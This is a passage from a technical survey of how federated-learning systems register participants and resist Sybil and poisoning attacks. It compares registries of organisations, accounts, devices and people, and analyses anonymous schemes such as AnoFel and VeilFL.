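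A participant can also add the full amount of noise itself, which protects it even if everyone else is fake. Boenisch and colleagues recommend that people who don't trust the server either do this or not take part. In a round with 100 participants, each would add about ten times as much noise as under the shared plan. If everyone did so, the noise in the sum would also be about ten times as large, and the model would be less accurate.

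## What registration takes in practice: organisations, accounts, devices and people

An independent issuer can vouch only for what it can check. A hospital can show a licence, but someone whose phone helps train a keyboard model cannot. In practice, registries list organisations, accounts, devices or people, and these differ greatly in how hard it is to get a second one.

| Registry of | Who vouches | What they check | What a second identity takes | Who can't join | Upkeep |
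|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | A licensing authority or company register | The organisation exists and the applicant speaks for it | A second licence, or an issuer who makes a mistake | Unlicensed organisations, and often foreign ones | Renewals, mergers, closures |
| Accounts | An email provider, website or phone network | The applicant controls the account | Another login, often free | Few people | Bans and password resets |
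| Devices | The manufacturer, Google or Apple | The hardware and software are genuine | Another phone, or a hacked one that vouches for others | Owners of some old or modified phones | Changes in the vendor's rules and certificates |
| People | A government or a biometric scheme | The applicant is a real person who hasn't registered before | Another person's help, or their stolen identity | People without papers, or who refuse a scan | Lost credentials, deaths, changes in the law |

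### Organisations

Checking an organisation takes a lot of work, but a federation of organisations usually has few members. Cao and Gong mention MELLODDY, a project in which leading pharmaceutical companies used federated learning to search for drugs. An organiser can look up every company in such a group.

The issuer has to establish that the organisation exists and that the applicant represents it. The issuer can use a public register of licensed hospitals to confirm that a hospital exists, but anyone can copy a licence number from the register, so having the number doesn't prove that the applicant represents the hospital. To check that, the issuer could call the hospital on a number it found independently and confirm the applicant's key, much as in OpenFL's phone check.

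Suppose registering each applicant takes two hours of staff time. Registering thirty hospitals would take 60 hours, but 100,000 phone owners would take 200,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for more than a hundred people.

A company record is much weaker evidence than a licence. A second hospital licence normally requires a second hospital, but in many countries anyone can set up a company online for a small fee. If a federation accepted every registered company, an attacker could found ten and enrol them all.

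The legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that banks use to tell companies apart, helps a little in detecting applicants with the same owner. Its public record lists the parent company that includes the applicant in its accounts, if there is one, so ten subsidiaries of one parent would stand out. The record would not link ten companies that one person owns privately, because they have no parent company to report. The code lapses unless the company renews it every year.

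Genuine licences can also give one owner too much influence. If a hospital chain owns six of the ten licensed hospitals in a federation, its management can outvote the other four even when updates are combined by taking their median. A merger can cause this during a training run without anyone cheating. The members therefore have to decide whether to count licences or owners, and the issuer has to keep checking who owns each member.

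Small clinics may lack the staff for the paperwork, and an issuer may have no way to verify a licence from another country.

### Accounts

When participants register with a login, the operator hardly has to check anything, and a new participant can join in a minute. Email accounts are usually free, so many websites also ask for a phone number and text a code to it. Attackers can buy these codes from sellers who run large banks of SIM cards.

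*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced a daily price index for such codes, covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The first column of prices below comes from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* and covers the year to July 2025. The second is the cost of matching 10,000 honest accounts, assuming a large order wouldn't change the price.

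| Country of the phone number | Average price of a code | Price of 10,000 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | \$4.93 | \$49,300 |
| Australia | \$3.24 | \$32,400 |
| United States | \$0.26 | \$2,600 |
| United Kingdom | \$0.10 | \$1,000 |
| Russia | \$0.08 | \$800 |

If an operator accepts phone numbers from any country, an attacker can buy verification codes wherever they are cheapest. Codes for Japanese numbers cost about 60 times as much as codes for Russian ones, but accepting only Japanese numbers would exclude almost everyone outside Japan.

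The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. A text-message check in these countries relies on the ID check done when someone gets a SIM card, so the phone shop acts as a hidden authority of the kind Douceur described. Prices can change when the law changes. Sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others.

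One SIM card can receive verification codes for hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover the card's cost by selling codes for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, and sales for other platforms are extra profit. An attacker who targets an obscure training run would therefore benefit from SIM cards that other customers have already paid for.

When the researchers bought verifications for fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large provider and more than 90% with another. If a buyer paid the American average of \$0.26 for every attempt, including failures, a working account would cost about \$1.24 from the first provider and at most \$0.29 from the second. The researchers attribute much of the difference to virtual phone numbers, which are cheap but which many platforms have learned to block. Numbers from physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers.

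### Devices

Google's system for training models on Android phones checks devices. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* that they wanted phones to take part anonymously, which ruled out user logins. For some protection against fake devices, the system uses remote attestation, in which each phone proves to the server that its hardware and software are genuine.

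Android's current attestation service for apps is called Play Integrity. It works roughly like this on recent phones:

1. The phone's secure hardware holds a signing key that Google recognises.
2. When the phone starts, it checks that its operating system is one the manufacturer approved. It also records whether the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, is locked against changes.
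3. When the app wants to join a training run, it requests an integrity token. The request includes a hash of what the app is about to send, so nobody can use the token for something else.
4. Google's servers evaluate the evidence from the phone and return a signed and encrypted token that contains a verdict.
5. The app passes the token to the aggregator, which reads the verdict and decides whether to admit the phone.

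The aggregator can choose how strict to be. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three levels and estimates how many positive verdicts disappeared when the company tightened its rules in May 2025:

| Verdict | What it shows | Fall in positive verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | This is a physical Android device, but its owner may have modified the software | 0.4% |
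| Device | The device is certified and runs an approved operating system with a locked bootloader | 0.4% |
| Strong | The same, and the device has had security updates within the last year | 14.5% |

The strong verdict excludes many older phones because their manufacturers have stopped releasing updates for them. All three verdicts require Google's app store and background services, so they exclude most phones sold in mainland China and any phone whose owner has removed Google's software.

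Ingress's *Updating our Google Play Integrity API settings* announced that the location-based phone game would use the API's basic verdict. This keeps players with modified phones in the game, but Google can't rule out that a device with only the basic verdict is passing the check on behalf of a virtual phone.

The simplest way around attestation is to buy real phones. Bonawitz and colleagues note that content farms could steer a model using phones that haven't been tampered with, but their paper doesn't address this attack. At the \$25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues cite, 10,000 phones would cost \$250,000, almost a hundred times the price of 10,000 American text-message codes.

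A hacked phone can lower an attacker's costs because it can sign for many copies of an app. Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* describes an attacker who modifies one device's operating system to do this. Apple considers the attack difficult and unlikely to cause widespread fraud, but it gives developers an approximate count of the keys that their app has had certified on a device in the past 30 days. A high count may mean that a compromised device is signing for many copies. Apple advises developers to assess the risk before they block anyone, since the count also rises when an honest owner reinstalls the app or restores a backup.

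If an aggregator allowed five keys per phone, an attacker who wanted 10,000 identities would need 2,000 hacked phones, which would cost \$50,000 at the same price. The limit is weaker in a long run because the count covers only 30 days. An attacker who added five keys a month would have 60 on a single phone after a year, unless old registrations expired.

### Leaked keys and returning phones

Attestation also fails if a manufacturer doesn't protect the private keys that sign attestations. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that this happened with some Android manufacturers. Anyone who copies such a key can make another device look genuine until Google revokes the key.

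Leaked keys are sold on a black market, but many buyers get poor value because Google often revokes a key within days or a couple of weeks once many people use it. A-SIT Plus therefore consider leaked keys unsuitable for most large campaigns. A short training run might still be vulnerable because it could finish before Google revokes the key. Training sahajBERT, for example, took only eight days.

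Revoking a key can also shut out honest owners. Manufacturers put the same key in many phones so that it can't identify any one of them. Revoking that key makes all of those phones fail the check, possibly an entire production batch. Newer phones avoid this by fetching short-lived certificates over the internet, which Android 15 made mandatory.

A genuine phone can register again under a new name, but Google's *Detect repeat abuse using device recall (beta)* describes a way to detect this. A developer can store three yes-or-no values for each phone on Google's servers, where they remain even if the owner resets the phone. An aggregator could set one value when a phone registers and another when it expels the phone. It would then recognise a phone that was already in use or banned without learning which phone it was. According to the Android Developers Blog (2025), a separate signal shows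 when a device has recently made an unusually high number of requests.

The aggregator has to record an offence within 14 days of the phone's last check, or wait for the next check. Google also suggests ignoring or resetting the recorded values after a long time, because phones change hands. Otherwise, someone who buys a second-hand phone could inherit its previous owner's ban.

These checks only help if developers keep them working. In *AttestLens*, MacDonald and Herwig (2026) examined 125,421 Android apps from April 2025 and found that about 90% referenced neither Play Integrity nor its predecessor, SafetyNet. Among the banking apps that referenced either one, 76% relied only on SafetyNet, which Google had shut down that January. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either never needed the check for their main functions or let users in when it failed. An aggregator that let clients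 in when the check failed would admit every Sybil once the service closed.

Registration checks can also shut out honest participants by mistake. According to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, phones with the newer kind of certificate switched to a new root certificate on 10 April 2026. A server that checks attestations itself would reject all attestations from those phones if it hadn't added the new root.

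### People

A device check counts phones, so someone with ten phones can register ten times. To limit each person to one registration, the issuer has to recognise applicants who have registered before.

Government documents make it fairly easy to check that nobody registers twice within one country, but a person with two nationalities can have two passports. The EU's digital identity wallet, which every member state has to offer by the end of 2026, lets people prove their identity from an app. A federation could rely on the government's check instead of inspecting documents itself, but it would first have to register with the authorities as a user of the wallet.

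The wallet must remain voluntary, and services may not disadvantage people who don't use it. A federation in the EU would therefore need a second way to register, and attackers would use that one if it were easier to cheat.

Criminals also sell accounts that have passed identity checks. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler that advertised TikTok accounts as real-name verified, which implies that they had cleared China's national ID system. Another shop offered Google Ads agency accounts, which are trusted more than ordinary ones, for £5 to €300. The advertisements don't show how many of the accounts work, but they suggest that an attacker may be able to buy a verified account instead of forging a passport.

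World, a project of Sam Altman's company Tools for Humanity, registers people with a device called the Orb, which photographs their irises, converts the images into a code and looks for a match among people already enrolled. This can prevent someone from enrolling twice, but they can still sell or lend their World ID.

In April 2025, 26.1 million people had a World ID, but the Orb had verified only 12.35 million of them, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs*. The company behind World ID had once predicted a billion users by 2023. Fortune (2025) reported about 13 million verified people in June 2025, and Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported 17.9 million in April 2026. By July 2026, more than 39 million people had joined and the Orb had verified more than 18 million, according to a company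 announcement carried by AAP (2026).

A federation that accepted any World ID would admit millions of accounts whose owners have never been scanned. Axios notes that each service decides which level of verification to require. Requiring Orb verification would exclude almost everyone who didn't enrol specially, since only 18 million people have it, about one in 450 worldwide.

Some schemes check that participants are distinct people without using biometric scans. Encointer participants meet in small groups at random places, all at the same time, while Idena participants solve puzzles within the same two-minute window. Both schemes follow Douceur's rule that tests must be simultaneous, and the limited resource they test is a person's presence or attention. Meetings exclude people who can't travel or are at work. Puzzles only work if AI models can't solve them, which is increasingly hard to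 ensure.

### Regulators and iris scans

World's iris scans have led to bans in Spain and Hong Kong and investigations in Germany and Argentina, according to Fortune. The company said that it stored no personal or biometric data and that the verification information stayed on the user's phone.

Tools for Humanity tried to return to Spain in 2026. On 23 January its data protection officer emailed the country's data protection agency about its plans, according to the agency (AEPD, 2026). The agency formally warned the company on 13 February that the scans could violate EU data protection law. PPC Land explains that the warning was a preventive measure, not a fine or a finding that the company had broken the law. The warning stopped the relaunch for the time being, as MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026) reported three days later.

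Colombia went further in October 2025, when its regulator ordered World to close permanently there and delete its users' personal data, including the iris codes. Nearly two million people had registered in the country, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. The companies appealed, but the regulator confirmed the order on 18 June 2026, which made it final, according to Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation*. Moss (2026), in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Operation*, adds that the regulator considers the ruling binding on any foreign firm that processes Colombians' data.

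Deleting iris codes protects privacy but removes the evidence that somebody has already enrolled. Unless the scheme also cancels the ID of anyone whose code it deletes, that person could enrol again in another country and hold two IDs.

### When a stricter check makes attacks cheaper

A stricter check usually makes false identities more expensive, but it may also drive away honest participants. This simple model compares the two effects. Suppose there are $h$ honest participants and a false identity costs $p$, including any registration fee or lost deposit. To match the honest participants in number, an attacker has to pay about

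$$h\times p$$

If the check drives away a fraction $d$ of the honest participants, the attacker only has to match the rest, which costs

$$(1-d)\times h\times p$$

A change from an old price to a new one therefore makes the attack more expensive only if

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}>\frac{1}{1-d}$$

Suppose a training run has 10,000 honest participants and false identities cost \$2 each. The organisers are considering a stricter check that would raise the price to \$3. The last column shows the share of participants that an attacker with \$9,000 could supply.

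| Check | Honest participants left | Cost of matching them | Attacker's share for \$9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10,000 | \$20,000 | 31% |
| Stricter, 10% leave | 9,000 | \$27,000 | 25% |
| Stricter, 40% leave | 6,000 | \$18,000 | 33% |

The stricter check reduces the number of Sybils the attacker can afford from 4,500 to 3,000, but if it also drives away 40% of honest participants, the Sybils make up a larger share of those who remain. With these numbers, the check weakens security if more than a third of honest participants leave.

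PoisonedFL broke several defences with one Sybil for every five honest participants. Registering that many Sybils would cost a fifth as much as registering one for each honest participant. The comparison between the two checks stays the same, because the attacker still needs fewer Sybils if some honest participants have left.

If requiring Google's strong verdict caused a loss of 14.5%, false identities would have to become at least 17% more expensive. An increase of that size seems likely if attackers have to buy phones, since a phone that still gets security updates probably costs more than one that doesn't. If an Orb scan were required from a random sample of the world's population, false identities would have to become 450 times as expensive.

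The attacker will also choose the cheapest way in, so the price is really

$$p=\min(p_{\text{buy}},\,p_{\text{rent}},\,p_{\text{steal}},\,p_{\text{bribe}})$$

where the four prices are those of buying a false identity, renting a real one, stealing one and bribing the issuer. Suppose a forged document costs \$200, but people will rent out their own verified accounts for \$20. A better scanner might raise the cost of forgery to \$1,000 without changing $p$ at all. If it also rejects some honest applicants by mistake, it makes the attack cheaper overall.

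The model assumes that every identity takes the same resources to obtain, but an attacker can use one hacked phone or leaked key to vouch for any number of devices. Most of the attacker's resources then go into the first identity, so adding honest participants offers little extra protection. Limiting the number of identities per device makes the resources needed for an attack grow with the number of participants again.

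It also matters who leaves. Owners of old phones tend to have less money, and if they can't take part, the model learns less about how they write. Their absence can also make targeted attacks easier, because fewer honest participants have the relevant data, as with the handwritten 1s in Fung and colleagues' experiment. Suppose 100 of 10,000 participants write in a particular dialect, and a stricter check drives away 80 of them. The total falls by less than 1%, but an attacker targeting the model's suggestions in that dialect may now have only 20 people to outweigh.

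### Lost keys

When a participant replaces a lost key, the old one must become invalid. A hospital can arrange the replacement with the issuer by phone. Someone who forgets a password can reset it by email, but then anyone who breaks into the email account can take over the identity.

On an iPhone, certified keys disappear whenever the owner reinstalls the app. The aggregator then receives a new key from the same phone, and if it keeps the old one on its list, the owner has two registrations.

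A biometric scheme can recognise a person who has lost their key by scanning them again. To issue a replacement safely, it has to cancel the old credential. Otherwise people could sell their credentials, report them lost and get new ones to sell. Cancellation also makes credentials less valuable on the black market, because a seller can always cancel the one they sold by requesting a replacement. This only works if the scheme can find a person's old credential, and Friedman and Resnick's intermediary is designed so that it can't.

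### What an issuer can do with its position

If a corrupt official sells hospital credentials for \$500, an attacker doesn't have to spend the millions it costs to build a hospital. The members of a small federation might still spot the fake hospital, but nobody would notice a thousand extra phones in a federation of a million.

Attestation also can't rule out fake clients created by the server if one company runs both the training and the attestation service, as Google does for its Gboard keyboard.

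Even an honest issuer has a lot of power over who can take part. When Google began requiring a recent security update for its strong verdict, many phones that had previously qualified lost it. A federation that used this verdict would have lost participants without changing its own rules. Google also adjusts verdicts automatically, for example when it detects excessive activity. It limits developers to 10,000 verdict requests per day unless they have a higher quota.

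The issuer in turn depends on regulators. Yoti, which makes an app for proving one's identity, planned to withdraw the app from Spain on 10 September 2026 after the data protection agency fined the company €950,000. *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (Rijo, 2026) reports that existing users could keep the app but would get no more updates, and that the app could return if an appeal succeeded. A federation that accepted only Yoti would have needed another way to register newcomers in Spain.

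Accepting several issuers reduces this dependence but makes duplicates easier. If three issuers each allow one credential per person, someone can get one from each and join three times. In a run with 100 honest participants who each register once, 34 attackers could then hold a majority with 102 registrations. To prevent this, the issuers would have to compare their records using an identifier that all three recognise as belonging to the same person.

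## What registration reveals, and how to prove membership anonymously

If several issuers share an identifier for each person, they can find duplicates, but anyone who obtains their records can also connect everything a person has done. Federated learning originally avoided this problem, because an aggregator can average updates without knowing who sent them. Cryptography can restore some of that anonymity by letting a participant prove that it is on the list of members without revealing which member it is. But an aggregator that can't tell members apart also can't easily recognise one that cheats.

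### What others can learn from a registry

The fact that someone took part in training can be sensitive. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi mention models trained on data about rare diseases or sexual abuse, where participation implies that someone is ill or a victim. Suppose a disease affects one person in 2,000 and a training run accepts only patients. Anyone who sees the registry knows that everyone on it has the disease. Even if nine healthy volunteers join for every patient, a listed person has a 10% chance of having the disease, which is 200 times the normal rate. Secure aggregation doesn't help, because it hides the updates but not the list of people who sent them.

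A lasting identity also connects a participant's updates across rounds. Suppose someone's data push a certain parameter in the same direction every time, and they hide this by adding independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each update. An observer who can pick out that person's updates from $T$ rounds and average them is left with noise of only

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

An observer who can link one participant's updates can average them, which after 100 rounds leaves a tenth of the original noise. A privacy guarantee accounts for this if it is calculated for the whole run rather than for a single round. If the observer can't link the updates, the average mixes in other people's data.

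Encrypting the updates doesn't hide which participants joined each round. If every phone has a 50% chance of joining each round, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible attendance patterns after 20 rounds. Someone who knows when a particular phone was switched off may be able to find it in the records, even if the records identify phones only by random-looking keys. Ten hospitals that all take part in every round can't be told apart this way, because their attendance is identical.

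A name also makes any information in an update personal. An analyst who finds signs of an HIV drug in an anonymous update learns that somebody takes it, and a name on the update would tell them who. With the hospital registry of Tertulino and colleagues, anyone who obtained a leaked update could compute its digest and find the sender's address on the ledger.

### What data-protection law requires

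The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, so it applies to a registry of phone owners. In a registry of hospitals, it applies only to personal details such as the names of contact people.

An operator needs a legal basis for keeping a registry of people, such as their consent or a legitimate interest in preventing abuse. It must tell them what data it keeps and why, collect only what it needs for that purpose, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. To prevent duplicate registrations, for example, it may have to store something derived from a passport, but probably not a photograph of the passport.

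If membership reveals an illness, the registry contains health data. The GDPR prohibits using health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. An operator that handles such data on a large scale must also assess the risks beforehand.

Replacing names with keys does not remove these duties. A key is still personal data for anyone who can reasonably connect it to a person, and the issuer usually can. Hashing a passport number also offers little protection, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and a graphics card can hash them all in seconds.

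People can also demand to see, correct or delete their data. İşler, van Kempen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FedPoP* that someone might ask a company to remove their contribution from a model already in use. The company would first have to confirm that this person took part, and it may have deleted the record showing that they did.

Deletion can also undo a ban. If a registry relies on consent to hold personal data, an expelled participant could withdraw that consent, demand deletion and register again. An operator that relies on its legitimate interest in preventing abuse has better grounds for refusing, although it can't keep a ban list forever without a reason. Nobody can delete data from a public ledger, so operators should keep personal data off it.

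### AnoFel: registering without a name

Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi's system, AnoFel, hides both who registers and who takes part in each round. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. All messages go through a public bulletin board where everyone can post but nobody can delete.

A participant registers like this:

1. Certifiers, such as hospitals, post their public keys on the board.
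2. The participant has a dataset $D$ and a master key pair, with the secret key $msk$ and the public key $mpk$. A certifier checks them and signs $D$ and $mpk$ together.
3. The participant picks a random number $r$ and computes the hash $C=H(D,mpk,r)$. This is its commitment. Nobody can work out $D$ from it, even by guessing, because they would also have to guess $r$.
4. The participant makes a new signing key pair with the public key $pk$, and computes the tag $H(msk,H(pk))$. The tag ties the new key to the master key without revealing the master key.
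5. It produces a zero-knowledge proof of four things: the commitment contains $D$ and $mpk$, one of the listed certifiers signed them, the participant knows the matching $msk$, and the tag is correct.
6. It signs the commitment, tag and proof with the new key and posts them.

The proof doesn't reveal which certifier signed. This matters because a signature from a cancer clinic would give away the type of data.

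In each round, the participant then does the following:

1. It downloads the current model from the board and trains it.
2. It encrypts its update for the committee of aggregators that runs the training. In the 2023 version, it also sends encrypted zeros to the committees of some other training runs, so that nobody can tell which run it is contributing to.
3. It makes another signing key and tag, and proves that it knows the contents of some commitment on the board. A Merkle tree keeps this proof short.
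4. It signs everything with the new key and posts it.

The committee adds the encrypted updates without decrypting them. A minimum number of its members must then cooperate to decrypt the sum. Because everyone downloads the same model from the board, the server can't secretly send a manipulated model to a single target.

### What AnoFel costs

Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi tested the 2023 version with up to 512 participants and a committee of three aggregators. Registration took each participant less than three seconds. These are the costs per round with 512 participants:

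| | MNIST | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the model | 61,700 | 832,000 |
| Time for each participant | 3.2 seconds | 17.5 seconds |
| Time for an aggregator | 13.3 seconds | 174.6 seconds |
| Data each participant posts | 9.2 MB | 124 MB |

Proving membership anonymously takes only a small part of a participant's time. The proof took 0.79 seconds with 16 participants and 1.25 seconds with 512. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, it took 7% of a participant's time, and most of the rest went on encrypting the update. A participant needed 2.8 times as long as with the masks of Bonawitz and colleagues, which hide updates but not identities, and up to 12 times as long in smaller groups.

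The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. On TinyImageNet, 512 participants would post about 63 GB per round. At the same ratio, a single update for a model with a billion parameters would be about 150 GB. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi suggest storing the updates elsewhere and posting only their hashes, but that storage would have to be anonymous too.

In the 2025 version, Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi reduced a participant's time on TinyImageNet to 8 seconds, which is still twice as long as with masks. The aggregators now add the privacy noise instead of the participants. This noise reportedly reduces accuracy by 8% to 12% on TinyImageNet, compared with less than 0.5% in the 2023 version.

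AnoFel doesn't hide internet addresses, so participants also need an anonymous network. Even with one, an observer can see who is silent if only those taking part send messages. The 2025 version notes that the others would therefore have to send dummy messages.

### One certificate, any number of updates

Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi assume that participants may cheat when they register but follow the rules during training. The proof shows that the sender has a certified dataset, but not that it trained on that dataset, so a registered participant could send random numbers. It could also disturb other training runs by replacing the encrypted zeros, which the researchers suggest preventing with an additional proof. They leave proofs of correct training to future work.

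The protocol also doesn't ensure that each participant counts only once. Mallory, who has one certificate, can register a second time by picking a new $r$ and a new signing key. Both commitments contain the same dataset and master key, but they look unrelated and the proofs reveal nothing that would connect them, so the board accepts both.

Mallory needs to register only once. Each update comes with a fresh signing key, so Mallory can post ten updates in one round and prove each time that the sender knows some commitment on the board. If nine honest participants post one update each, Mallory has sent ten of the 19 updates. The tags don't show that those ten came from the same sender, because each tag depends on the fresh key.

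The certificates, which the paper presents as a defence against Sybil attacks, only keep out people without one. The privacy proofs are unaffected because a participant who follows the rules would submit only once, but a Sybil attacker breaks the rules.

AnoFel's tags resemble those in Zerocash, a design for a private cryptocurrency. Zerocash also has a check against double spending, which has no equivalent in AnoFel. Every coin has a serial number that its owner must reveal when spending it, so a repeated number shows that someone is trying to spend the coin again.

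### A serial number for every round

To prevent duplicate submissions, each participant can compute a serial number from its secret and the round number, for example $H(\text{secret},\text{round})$, and prove in zero knowledge that it used the secret from its registration. The same secret always gives the same number within a round, so a second submission can be detected. The number changes each round, and nobody without the secret can link it to the previous one.

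Mishra, Abidin and Preneel (2026), in *VeilFL*, compute the serial number as

$$N=b^{u}$$

where $u$ is the participant's secret and $b$ is a base that everyone obtains by hashing the details of the round. The calculation takes place in a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly recover $u$ from $N$ and $b$.

Here is an example with small numbers. All results are remainders after division by 23, and the base is 3 in round 5 and 2 in round 6:

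| | Alice, $u=4$ | Bob, $u=7$ | Carol, $u=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 5 | $3^4\to 12$ | $3^7\to 2$ | $3^9\to 18$ |
| Round 6 | $2^4\to 16$ | $2^7\to 13$ | $2^9\to 6$ |

Suppose Alice sends two updates in round 5. The aggregator receives the serial numbers 12, 2, 18 and 12. It knows that one participant submitted twice, but not that it was Alice. In round 6 it receives 16, 13 and 6, and can't tell which of them belongs to the participant who cheated. (With numbers this small, anyone could try every possible secret. Real secrets have more than 70 digits.)

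In VeilFL, if different updates share a serial number, the aggregators discard all of them. They ignore exact repeats, so a phone that resends a message after losing its connection isn't penalized. But a participant that crashes after submitting, trains again and sends a different update in the same round would look like it was cheating.

The secret has to be hard to guess. If hospitals used their licence numbers, anyone could hash every licence number together with the round and find out who took part. The issuer shouldn't know the secret, or it could compute the serial numbers itself. VeilFL participants therefore choose their own secrets and give the issuer only a value derived from them. When a participant renews its credential, the issuer checks that this value hasn't changed, because a participant that switched to a new secret could get a new serial number in the same round.

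AnoFel could compute serial numbers from the master key, which would expose double submissions and double registrations with the same master key. Someone who had obtained certificates for two master keys would still count twice. VeilFL has the same limitation and leaves Sybil registration outside its scope. Serial numbers enforce one update per credential, so the issuer must still ensure that each entity gets only one credential.

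Everyone also has to use the same round number. The anonymous variant of the hospital registry, which Tertulino and colleagues did not evaluate, uses zero-knowledge membership proofs, but its serial numbers depend on a counter of accepted submissions instead of the training round. If the counter is at 40 when a hospital submits, the serial number is computed from the hospital's secret and 40. Once the registry accepts the update, the counter moves to 41, and the same hospital can submit again in the same round with a different serial number.

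### Why anonymity makes cheats harder to catch

Serial numbers let the aggregator count participants correctly, but they don't show whether an update is harmful. Most defences that try to determine this need information that anonymous systems hide:

| Defence | Updates are readable but unlinkable | Updates are also encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean or Krum | Works if serial numbers prevent duplicates | Fails, because the aggregator can't compare updates |
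| FoolsGold | Fails, because participants have no histories | Fails |
| Ordinary ban list | Fails, because an expelled member looks like any other | Fails |
| Limit on the size of updates | Works | Works if participants can prove the size |

Removing the names and leaving the updates readable may not keep a federation in the middle column, because an update can reveal who sent it. A children's hospital has different patients from a general hospital, so its updates are likely to differ from the others in similar ways each round. Someone who knows the members could recognise the hospital from this pattern. Encrypting the updates prevents this, but then the aggregator can't compute a median without much heavier cryptography.

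This loss is serious because, in the hospital experiments, the median stopped dishonest hospitals with valid credentials, while a size limit did little against Sybils that trained on swapped outcomes.

The value of anonymity therefore depends on who takes part. If ten hospitals have publicly announced that they are training a model together, hiding which of them took part in a round achieves little, and they are probably better off naming the sender of each update and aggregating the updates with a median. For patients who train a model on their own phones, the list of participants may be the most sensitive information.

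### Pseudonyms that last for one task

A participant can compute its pseudonym from its secret and the name of the training task instead of the round. The aggregator then sees the same pseudonym throughout the task and can keep a history and enforce a ban. The participant has a different pseudonym in each task. Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers work in much the same way, with one name per community.

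In return, participants give up unlinkability within the task. Suppose a pseudonym is missing from rounds 12 to 15, and one hospital is known to have lost power at that time. Anyone who connects the two can attribute all of that pseudonym's updates to the hospital.

Pseudonyms can also change every few rounds. If a detector needs three rounds of history to catch an attacker, and pseudonyms last ten rounds, the attacker can be active in three rounds out of ten. If pseudonyms last for an entire 100-round task, that falls to three rounds out of 100. If they change every round, the detector never catches the attacker. Longer-lasting pseudonyms make bans more effective but reveal more about honest participants.

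### Blocking someone without knowing who they are

Anonymous blocklists keep an offender out without a lasting pseudonym. Mishra and colleagues mention three systems that can do this: Nymble, BLAC and WhiteCloak.

BLAC has each user prove that none of the entries on the blocklist are theirs. The serial numbers from the example show how this could work. Suppose the aggregator decides that the update with serial number 12 in round 5 was malicious, and puts 12 on the list. To take part in round 6, each participant has to prove in zero knowledge that

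$$3^{u}\neq 12$$

for the secret $u$ in its credential. Bob can do this because his result is 2, and Carol can because hers is 18. Alice can't, so she is locked out, although nobody has learned that the update was hers.

The aggregator's work grows with the length of the list. With 1,000 entries and 512 participants, it would have to check 512,000 such statements in every round. Nymble avoids this by relying on a third party to help a website recognise a blocked user's later visits for a limited time. Users must then trust that party not to help the website recognise users who have not been blocked.

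A blocklist also needs someone to decide which updates belong on it. If the updates are encrypted, the aggregator may notice that the model has got worse but be unable to tell which update caused it.

### Identifying only repeat offenders

VeilFL deals with part of this problem by checking the size of hidden updates. Each participant splits its update $x$ into a random part $x_0$ and the remainder $x_1=x-x_0$, and sends one part to each of two aggregators. Neither part alone reveals anything about $x$. Each aggregator sums the parts it receives, and adding the two totals gives the sum of the updates.

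A protocol called PINE lets the aggregators check that

$$\sum_i x_i^2\le B$$

for an agreed limit $B$, without seeing $x$. If an update is too large, they leave it out of the sum. An honest participant might exceed the limit by accident, so VeilFL doesn't identify anyone after a single fault.

Every update contains an encrypted handle, $g^u$, where $g$ is a fixed base and $u$ is the same secret as in the serial number. The handle is the same in every round, but normally nobody decrypts it. To encrypt it, the participant picks a random number $\rho$ and computes

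$$R=g^{\rho},\qquad S=g^{u}\,Y^{\rho}$$

where $Y=g^y$ is a public key whose secret $y$ is shared among the members of a tracing committee. If enough members cooperate, they can compute $R^y=g^{\rho y}=Y^{\rho}$ and divide $S$ by it, which leaves $g^u$.

When something goes wrong, the system reveals information in stages:

1. The aggregators report a fault to a public log. Only duplicates and oversized updates count as faults.
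2. The tracing committee decrypts the handle in that update. The log can now count faults by the same participant, but nobody knows who it is.
3. After $q$ faults with the same handle, a second committee uses its own secret, $\kappa$, to compute $(g^u)^{\kappa}$. This is the value that the issuer stored when the participant registered, so the issuer can look up the name.

Someone who knows a participant's handle, $g^u$, can't use it to find that participant's other updates. VeilFL derives the base for the serial numbers, $b$, directly from a hash, so nobody knows a number $a$ such that $b=g^a$. Anyone who did could compute $(g^u)^a=b^u$ and recognise the participant's serial number in that round.

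The prototype's cryptography is fast. Creating a submission took 2.11 milliseconds and checking one took 3.01 milliseconds, or 1.86 each when the aggregators checked 1,000 together. The public part of a submission is 608 bytes, regardless of model size. Decrypting a handle or identifying an offender took at most 4.3 milliseconds.

But VeilFL requires a lot of trust. If the two aggregators colluded, they could combine the two halves of every update. They could also falsely report honest participants for oversized updates, because no one can repeat the private check from the log. If enough members of the tracing committee were corrupt, they could decrypt honest participants' handles and follow those participants from round to round.

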